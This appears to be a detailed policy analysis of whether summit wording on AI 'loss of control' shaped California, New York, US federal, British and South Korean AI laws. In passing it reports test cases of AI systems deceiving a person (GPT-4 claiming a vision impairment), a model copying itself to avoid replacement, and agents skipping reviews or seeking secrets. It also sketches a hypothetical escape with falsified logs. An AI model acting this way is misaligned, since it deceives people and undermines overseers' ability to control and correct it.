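California legislators apparently did not take their wording from the summits. After Bletchley, they wrote two major bills on frontier AI, SB 1047 and SB 53, and both deal with models that escape human control. Neither bill repeats a distinctive phrase from a summit text, and the committee staff who explained the bills to legislators named other sources. A few of those sources have their own links to Bletchley, so the summit may have influenced the bills indirectly. New York's legislators seem to have taken their wording mainly from California.

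### SB 1047 and the date check

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, almost exactly halfway between the two summits. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments before the final text went to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in September 2024. A phrase in the bill could therefore have been written before or after the Seoul statement. Wiener had also published an outline of a bill on frontier AI in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit.

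The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill's 20 March version, describes two provisions that bear on control. The first aims to prevent severe harms, including $500 million or more of damage by a model that "autonomously engages" in what would be a crime for a person. The second would require developers who could not rule out dangerous capabilities to be able to shut their models down completely, which the committee called a "kill switch". Both provisions were in the bill two months before ministers met in Seoul, so neither came from the ministerial statement. The Bletchley Declaration was early enough to be a source, but it mentions neither autonomous crime nor shutting a model down.

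The bill's June draft, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident". The term covered certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. These events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape of the model weights".

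The Seoul statement was public by then, so this definition could have drawn on it, but the wording makes that unlikely. The bill's reference to a user's request is the closest it comes to the ministers' "without explicit human approval or permission", and the two conditions would work differently. If a user told an agent to finish a job by any means and it copied itself to another server, a developer could argue that the copying was part of what the user had requested. Under the Seoul wording, the copying would still lack explicit approval. The bill's definition also doesn't mention replication or evading oversight, and its drafters could have thought of model weights escaping without the summits.

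The shutdown requirement is closer in spirit to the Bletchley draft, which warned about AI systems that "reduce human control", than to the final Declaration. Open-source developers worried that they would have to guarantee the shutdown of models that other people had downloaded, so the committee limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. A copy that had escaped to somebody else's server, when a shutdown would have been most useful, would arguably have fallen outside the requirement.

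In presenting the bill, Wiener himself emphasized dangers other than AI systems escaping control. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime".

### Where the "loss of control" quotation came from

The most dramatic words about control in the June analysis came from AI company employees. Staff opened with a long quotation from an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), which warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". They repeated those words a page later to describe the danger that the bill addressed. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the letter, which is dated 4 June. (The committee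 dated it to 2 June and mentioned only OpenAI.)

In their letter, Hilton and colleagues cited the Bletchley Declaration (reference 6), along with statements by the American and British governments, as evidence that governments had acknowledged the risks of AI. But they did not use its wording on control. Their excerpt starts with the Declaration's concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which comes shortly after "unintended issues of control", and continues to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They may have wanted the stronger passage. They did not cite the Seoul statement, which was then 13 days old.

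The committee's analysis of SB 1047 quoted the letter without its reference numbers. A legislator who read it would have learnt that "governments across the world" had acknowledged the risks, but not that some of them had done so at Bletchley. The analysis comes no closer to mentioning a summit.

Hilton and colleagues also wrote in the letter that AI companies have financial incentives "to avoid effective oversight", by which they meant governments' supervision of companies. The wording resembles the Seoul ministers' phrase "evade human oversight", which describes something a model might do. A search of legislative papers for "oversight" near "avoid" or "evade" would find many passages like this, most of them unrelated to controlling a model.

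### Which sources did California's committees name?

Staff cited many earlier texts on the dangers of AI. Both committees quoted the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter, published more than seven months before the Bletchley summit, asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Both committees also listed the Asilomar Principles, which researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in 2017. The principles include maintaining human control over AI, and the state legislature formally endorsed them in 2018, five years before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration.

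Staff did cite international sources. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed the definitions of AI used by the OECD, the EU and the American standards agency, and explained how it had combined them to define AI in the bill. It also acknowledged that SB 1047's computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. If anyone had adapted the summits' wording on control, the analyses would have been a natural place to mention it.

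The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 from June 2024, its final analysis of SB 53 from September 2025, and the findings at the start of SB 53 don't mention either summit. This is fairly weak evidence that the bills' wording didn't come from the summits, because people don't cite everything they read. A reference could also appear in many other places. BillSponsor lists nine official analyses of SB 1047 alone, and legislators debated both bills at hearings.

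### What does SB 53 require?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group to advise on frontier models, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on its report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risks, but it does not require an off switch or prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

The control wording is mostly in two definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

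- access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or their modification or exfiltration, if somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality;
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it.

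A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The other definition, of "catastrophic risk", covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

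The law doesn't define "loss of control". The codified definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, run from "affiliate" to "property" and don't include the term. A regulator could apply Bengio and colleagues' strict test, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, or a much looser one. The requirement of death or bodily injury will probably matter more in practice, since it excludes most minor failures under any definition.

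### Comparing SB 53 with the summit texts

"Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is the phrase that most resembles the Seoul statement, but it is closer to American sources. Anderljung and colleagues wrote about "evading human control" in 2023, and the executive order used "evasion of human control or oversight", while the ministers in Seoul used only "oversight". All of these phrases are short and fairly obvious, so their similarity is not evidence of borrowing.

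Unlike the summit texts, SB 53 also specifies whose control a model might evade. It names the developer or the user, so evading either one is enough. If a criminal instructs an agent to break out of its developer's systems, the law's wording covers the agent because it is evading its developer, even though it is obeying its user. Neither summit passage covers agents that somebody has told to escape.

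SB 53 shares the exact phrase "meaningful human oversight" with the Seoul paragraph, which says developers should build it in. But the phrase was not in the earlier draft of the bill. In July 2025 the equivalent clause referred to crimes that a model committed "with limited human intervention", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By 5 September drafters had changed this to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They had an obvious model in New York, where the legislature had just passed a bill about AI acting with "no meaningful human intervention". The committee compared the two bills in its September analysis, so staff knew the New York text. Drafters could have added "oversight" because the word is so common in this field.

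The two texts also use the phrase differently. The Seoul ministers were worried about models that defeat oversight, whereas SB 53's clause applies where oversight is absent, even if nobody ever tried to supervise the model. For example, a fraudster who left an agent running unsupervised would meet that part of the definition even if the agent evaded no one.

A third phrase has a much clearer origin. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from a company's own use of its models, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, warns that capable AI systems may develop deceptive behaviour, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms". The phrase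 was in the bill by 8 July, after the report was published.

"Circumventing oversight mechanisms" is only three words long and resembles the Seoul ministers' "safeguard circumvention", so the wording alone doesn't establish its source. California's legislators settled the matter by crediting the working group in SB 53's findings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quoted this passage of the report to explain why developers must tell the state about risks from internal use. None of the extracts it quoted mentions either summit, although the report may do so elsewhere.

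### Indirect links to Bletchley and Seoul

The September analysis contains the core phrase of the Seoul paragraph, "evade human oversight", word for word. Staff wrote that some AI systems had shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight" and gave examples from tests. GPT-4 had tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the person asked whether it was a bot. Another model, which was due to be replaced, had copied its code to the computer meant for the new version.

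The footnote for the phrase cites the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The committee also took its overall classification of risks from the report, which puts loss of control under "malfunctions" rather than "malicious use". SB 53's findings similarly mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give loss of control as an example.

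This is probably the best argument that Bletchley influenced SB 53. The report organised the evidence in a way that Californian staff found useful. But this influenced how legislators thought about the problem and doesn't make the Declaration the source of their wording. Bengio, who led the assessment, had worked on much of this vocabulary with Shevlane and colleagues months before the summit.

The summit wording could also have reached SB 53 through the EU's AI Act. Recital 110 of the Act contains the Bletchley phrase, and the September analysis names the Act as an inspiration for SB 53, along with SB 1047 and the working group's report. But where staff discussed the Act, they were interested in its criteria for which models to regulate, and SB 53 contains none of the recital's wording on alignment.

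The closest connection to Seoul may be through company pledges rather than the Ministerial Statement. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 put into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made on safety testing and safety protocols. These could be the companies' 2024 pledges in Seoul, their 2023 pledges to the White House, or both, since all four had made each set.

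The structure of the law fits the Seoul pledges better. Both rely on published frameworks in which each company sets its own risk thresholds, and both let the company revise its framework if it publicly explains why. But under California's SB 53, unlike the pledges, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind before the Seoul summit, and the practice is attributed to "major artificial intelligence developers" in AGORA's copy of the law, so legislators could have borrowed it directly from the companies. Even so, the company commitments are a better starting point than paragraph 1.4 for the claim that Seoul shaped American law.

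### New York and other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a clearer case of copying. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defines a safety incident in much the same words as SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Both use the same phrases about a model acting "other than at the request of a user" and about the escape of model weights, and the shared text is long enough to count as verbatim reuse.

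Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's SB 53. Her office acknowledged that the act built on California's framework, and the amended version largely uses that state's approach to catastrophic risk and control. Companies still have 72 hours to report an incident, as in the original bill. The penalties are much lower than the original's, which were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

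The Californian evidence doesn't settle the question for other states. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 and Hawaii's SB 2572 of 2024 have their own sponsors and committee papers, which would need the same kind of search before anyone could grade the bills. Any reference to a summit in the Hawaiian bill would almost certainly be to Bletchley, because the state's regular legislative session ends in early May and the Seoul summit was later that month.

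### Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their systems. The dangers to be tested include a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines broadly. The definition includes an AI system that acts against its instructions, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

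That list covers the same subjects as the two summit passages. Unintended goals correspond to the Bletchley wording about alignment, and subverting oversight to the Seoul paragraph. But these ideas were common in AI research by 2025, and the senators worded them differently. Judged by wording alone, the definition is at most a parallel to the summit texts.

The definition is also far wider than SB 53's approach. Read literally, it would cover a customer-service chatbot that ignored an instruction to answer in French, even if nobody had been hurt and the operator could switch it off immediately. This breadth matters less in a testing programme, where officials want to find small failures before they become large ones, than it would in a law that imposed a fine for each incident.

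The table summarises the American wording. Each grade describes the link between the text and the source in the third column. None of these sources is a summit text.

| Text | Key words | Nearest earlier source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | A model that "autonomously engages" in criminal conduct | No close match | None |
| SB 1047, Assembly analysis | "Loss of control of autonomous AI systems" | Hilton and colleagues' open letter | Verbatim reuse and acknowledged source |
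| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Executive order and Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Parallel wording |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Parallel wording, though borrowing is likely |
| SB 53, framework duty | "Circumventing oversight mechanisms" | California report, June 2025 | Verbatim reuse and acknowledged source |
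| SB 53, findings | "Malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control | First *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Similar scheme, with the report cited in the committee's analysis |
| RAISE Act as passed | Behaviour "other than at the request of a user" | SB 1047 | Verbatim reuse |
| RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk and control | SB 53 | Acknowledged source |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss-of-control scenario | No single source | Parallel wording at most |

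### If a model escapes and harms nobody

Suppose a company is testing a frontier model internally. The model copies its weights to an outside server without approval and starts running there. Engineers notice four days later and delete the copy. The copy hasn't hurt anyone or damaged anything.

Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement fits this case well because the model has replicated autonomously without explicit human approval, which the ministers give as an example of evading human oversight, whether or not it causes harm. But the statement does not legally require the company to tell anyone.

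Recital 110 fits too, because it mentions issues of control and models that copy themselves. If the EU's rules on systemic risk apply to the model, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and mitigate the danger. The provider probably does not have to report a serious incident, because nobody was harmed.

Copying the weights to another server looks like exfiltration, and the engineers lost control of the copy for four days. But California's SB 53 makes exfiltration and loss of control reportable only if somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury. No catastrophic risk has materialised either, so if the model didn't deceive anyone, the company does not have to report the escape as a critical safety incident.

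The answer was different two months before the law passed, because the July 2025 draft made any exfiltration of model weights reportable, whether or not it caused harm. Legislators narrowed this and other clauses to meet opponents' objections. The next table varies the facts to show what difference this makes.

| What happens | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| The copy harms nobody, and the model made no attempt to hide it | Report | No report |
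| The copy harms nobody, but the model falsified its activity logs to hide it | Report | Report only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| The copy steals $200 million and injures nobody | Report | Probably no report, unless there was deception of that kind |
| The copy disrupts a hospital's systems and one patient is injured | Report | Report |
| The copy causes $1.2 billion in property damage | Report | Report |

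The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, therefore doesn't apply to every incident. A single injury, such as a patient's broken arm, must be reported if loss of control caused it. The threshold matters most when the damage is purely financial, so a theft of $200 million can fall outside the reporting duty.

It also matters when a model deceives its developer and no harm follows. The company has to decide whether the falsified logs demonstrate a materially increased risk of something on that scale. An engineer might reasonably think so, because a model that can hide one copy could hide others. The company's lawyers could reply that the copy had no access to anything dangerous, so mass casualties were no likelier than before. The law doesn't say how much the risk must rise to be "materially increased".

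Opponents of the bill had practical objections to broad reporting. Business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty was too high for what could be a paperwork error. But harmless escapes are useful warnings, and a state that hears about escapes only after somebody is injured can't learn from the earlier ones. SB 53's findings give monitoring of "ongoing and emerging risks" as a purpose of incident reports.

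State officials might still learn of the escape in other ways. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If the assessment covered the escape, officials could read about it in the summary. An employee responsible for safety could also report the escape, with legal protection if it pointed to a specific and substantial danger. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the public has no right to see either.

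## Did Britain and South Korea put the wording into their own laws?

As of early December 2026, neither Britain nor South Korea seems to have a law in force that uses the summit wording. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, although its government has added a clause on the "loss of oversight or control" of AI agents to a cyber security bill. South Korea has a binding AI law with safety duties for the largest models, but the duties are general and don't mention loss of control.

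### What Britain did instead of legislating

The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, says Britain adopted "non-statutory principles regarding loss of control" when it signed the summit declarations. The government gave the practical work to the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at Bletchley and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Two of the institute's teams work on the subject. The control team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining the people in charge of them. In one arrangement, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour for a person to check. The alignment team funds research into making systems do what people intend, preferably by methods that need little human supervision. The institute treats these as separate problems, although the Bletchley phrase combined them.

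The institute relies on cooperation for access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced in October 2026 that testing had resumed. The British government said in January 2025 that it intended to make the institute a statutory body. This might help the institute deal with companies, but a British statute could not overrule an American ban.

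### MI5's warning and its use in Parliament

The best-known British wording comes from Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the domestic security service. In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, he spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

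The Seoul ministers wrote "evade human oversight", without "and control". The British summary of the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control has all five of McCallum's words in the same order, so it is closer to his wording than either agreed text is. MI5 could have taken the words from that summary or from colleagues at the AI Security Institute, whom he mentioned in the same passage. But he named no source, and the words are common enough in this field that a speechwriter might have put them together independently.

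Members of Parliament then repeated the sentence for months. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of a written question from December, includes most of the sentence but does not mention MI5. A peer quoted it again on 26 January 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

The longest discussion was on 8 January, when Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" in view of McCallum's warning. He thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence at home and seek an international ban. These demands go far beyond the summit texts.

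Lord Colgrain, another Conservative, mentioned the Bletchley Declaration as part of his party's record but did not quote it. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee distinguished intentional harm from "unintentional or reckless harm", and thought the second would be harder to regulate. The Declaration makes a similar distinction, but it is a common one in law.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, disputed the question's premise. She argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible", where nobody could see clearly or intervene in time, not because AI suddenly became clever. If she is right, a law that covers only evasive behaviour by models, as the Seoul paragraph does, would miss much of the problem.

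The Lords Library's briefing for the debate contains the clearest use of a summit text. It quotes the Bletchley sentence on "unintended issues of control" in full and names the Declaration as the source. For Seoul, the briefing cites the leaders' declaration but does not mention the ministers' paragraph on models that evade oversight, which was the agreed summit text closest to the words Lord Fairfax had quoted.

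### The promised AI bill

| Date | The government's position |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour's manifesto promises "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models |
| July 2024 | The new government repeats the promise in the King's Speech |
| March 2025 | A minister says the government is refining its proposals and will consult "in due course" |
| June 2025 | The Guardian reports that ministers have dropped plans for a short bill in favour of a broader one in the next session |
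| December 2025 | The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, says she is thinking about "specific areas" and not "a big all-encompassing bill" |
| October 2026 | The government proposes AI measures in an existing cyber security bill |

The delay frustrated people with different aims. In the January debate, Lord Colgrain complained that companies had to prepare for possibly strict rules without knowing what they would be. Baroness Cass wanted legislation because she thought Britain might have less than five years to act on superintelligence.

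Pressure for legislation grew in September 2026. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its recommendation covered far more than loss of control because it followed a broader inquiry. The committee had spent more than a year on *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (UK Parliament), which examined what rules people's rights might require. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

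### A clause on AI agents in a cyber security bill

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. The bill's overview, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, presents it as a reform of 2018 regulations that protect services such as electricity, water and the NHS from cyberattacks.

On 12 October 2026 ministers said they would explore changing the bill to deal with AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes one of the dangers as "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The Seoul statement also contains "evade human oversight", but "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight" is almost exactly McCallum's wording, without "which may" and "and control". Ministers had been answering questions about his sentence for a year, so if the Cabinet Office took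 the phrase from somewhere, MI5 is a more likely source than the Seoul statement.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also thought any duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of such incidents.

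The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, says in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident.

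This wording describes what people have lost, whereas the Seoul statement describes what a model does. On its face, it would therefore cover both an agent that escaped by accident and one whose builder wanted it to escape, without the gaps left by "unintended" in the Bletchley Declaration and "explicit human approval" in the Seoul statement. Its weakness is the word "loss". Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", and that many businesses have never monitored their agents. A regulator could answer that a company loses control of an agent whenever the agent does something the company can't stop, even if no one was watching, but the part about oversight is harder to defend.

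Miller also notes that the clause applies only after an incident. His company found its own agents changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews, often 50 to 100 steps into a task. One tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. Reporting a near miss like that would be voluntary. California's SB 53 similarly leaves out many escapes that hurt nobody.

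Critics disagree about how much power the clause gives ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions. A developer could be covered by the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. If Smith is right, the bill would partly address Polo's complaint that developers had no obligations, but this is an opponent's reading of a broad power, and its effect will depend largely on the secondary legislation.

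The bill had apparently not become law by about 1 December, when IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming". The day before, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The first of its four proposed principles is that AI "does what we want" and that people can notice a failure and "step in". This principle covers alignment, oversight and control in plainer words than either summit text, but the compact would be another international agreement and not, by itself, a British law.

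### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 after merging 19 bills that members had introduced since a new assembly convened at the end of May that year. The drafters could therefore have used the Seoul statement, although some of the bills revived proposals from the previous assembly.

Article 32 sets safety duties for AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree. The implementing decree sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure used in President Biden's order. A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results to the science ministry.

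These duties are broad enough to include a model that evades oversight, but the article does not mention evasion, replication or loss of control. Article 34 separately requires that people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare or recruitment. Article 34 is closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems than to the Seoul paragraph, because whether it applies depends more on what a system is used for than on how advanced it is.

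No provision of the act or decree is known to cite either summit, and no known official explanation credits one. Such a reference is more likely to appear in the ministry's guidance, because it is more detailed than the law. Since the act is in Korean, any copied wording would come from a translation, which makes short matches even less reliable as evidence.

The two host governments met again in Seoul in December 2025. In their joint statement, *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum* (2025), they promised that their AI institutes would collaborate on "emerging AI safety and security risks". The statement doesn't mention control or evading oversight, and its passage on AI begins with the opportunities.

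### Brazil, Canada and Japan

No AI law or bill in Canada, Brazil or Japan is confirmed to use wording from either summit text. The original version of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act dates from June 2022, well before Bletchley, and the bill died in January 2025. Brazil's main AI bill dates from May 2023, also before Bletchley, but senators rewrote much of it before approving it in December 2024 and could have borrowed a phrase then. Japan's law of May 2025 mostly promotes AI research and use, and has no penalties for companies.

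### Did governments prefer voluntary measures, or were the phrases too vague?

A preference for voluntary measures fits Britain's record fairly well up to 2024. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper relied on existing regulators and on principles without legal force, partly to avoid "stifling innovation". Such a preference fits the Labour government's record less well, since Labour had promised binding rules and then postponed them.

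Dependence on foreign developers probably explains some of that delay. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding a "kill switch" to the cyber bill, the government replied that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere (TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*). Smith cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. A government that wants early access to American models has a reason to be careful about regulating them.

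This explanation fits South Korea less well because it did pass a binding law. The law was mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and a promise of at least a year without fines. Its legislators could impose a duty to manage risk without listing the risks, so they didn't need the summits' wording.

There is good evidence that the phrases are vague. RAND, a research organisation that the British government had commissioned to study loss-of-control emergencies, recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on a clear definition of loss of control. In March 2026 somebody asked the technology department how it defined the term. The reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins with models behaving in "unintended or unforeseen ways", then describes the AI Security Institute's research into both the capability to evade human control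 and the propensity to act in misaligned ways. The Seoul statement contains the same two ideas, which work better as a description of a research programme than as a definition of an event.

But legislators elsewhere have used similar wording despite its vagueness. California enacted "loss of control" without defining it, and the British government put "loss of oversight or control" into its own amendment. When MPs debated the clause, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the minister for an example of what it would cover. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her.
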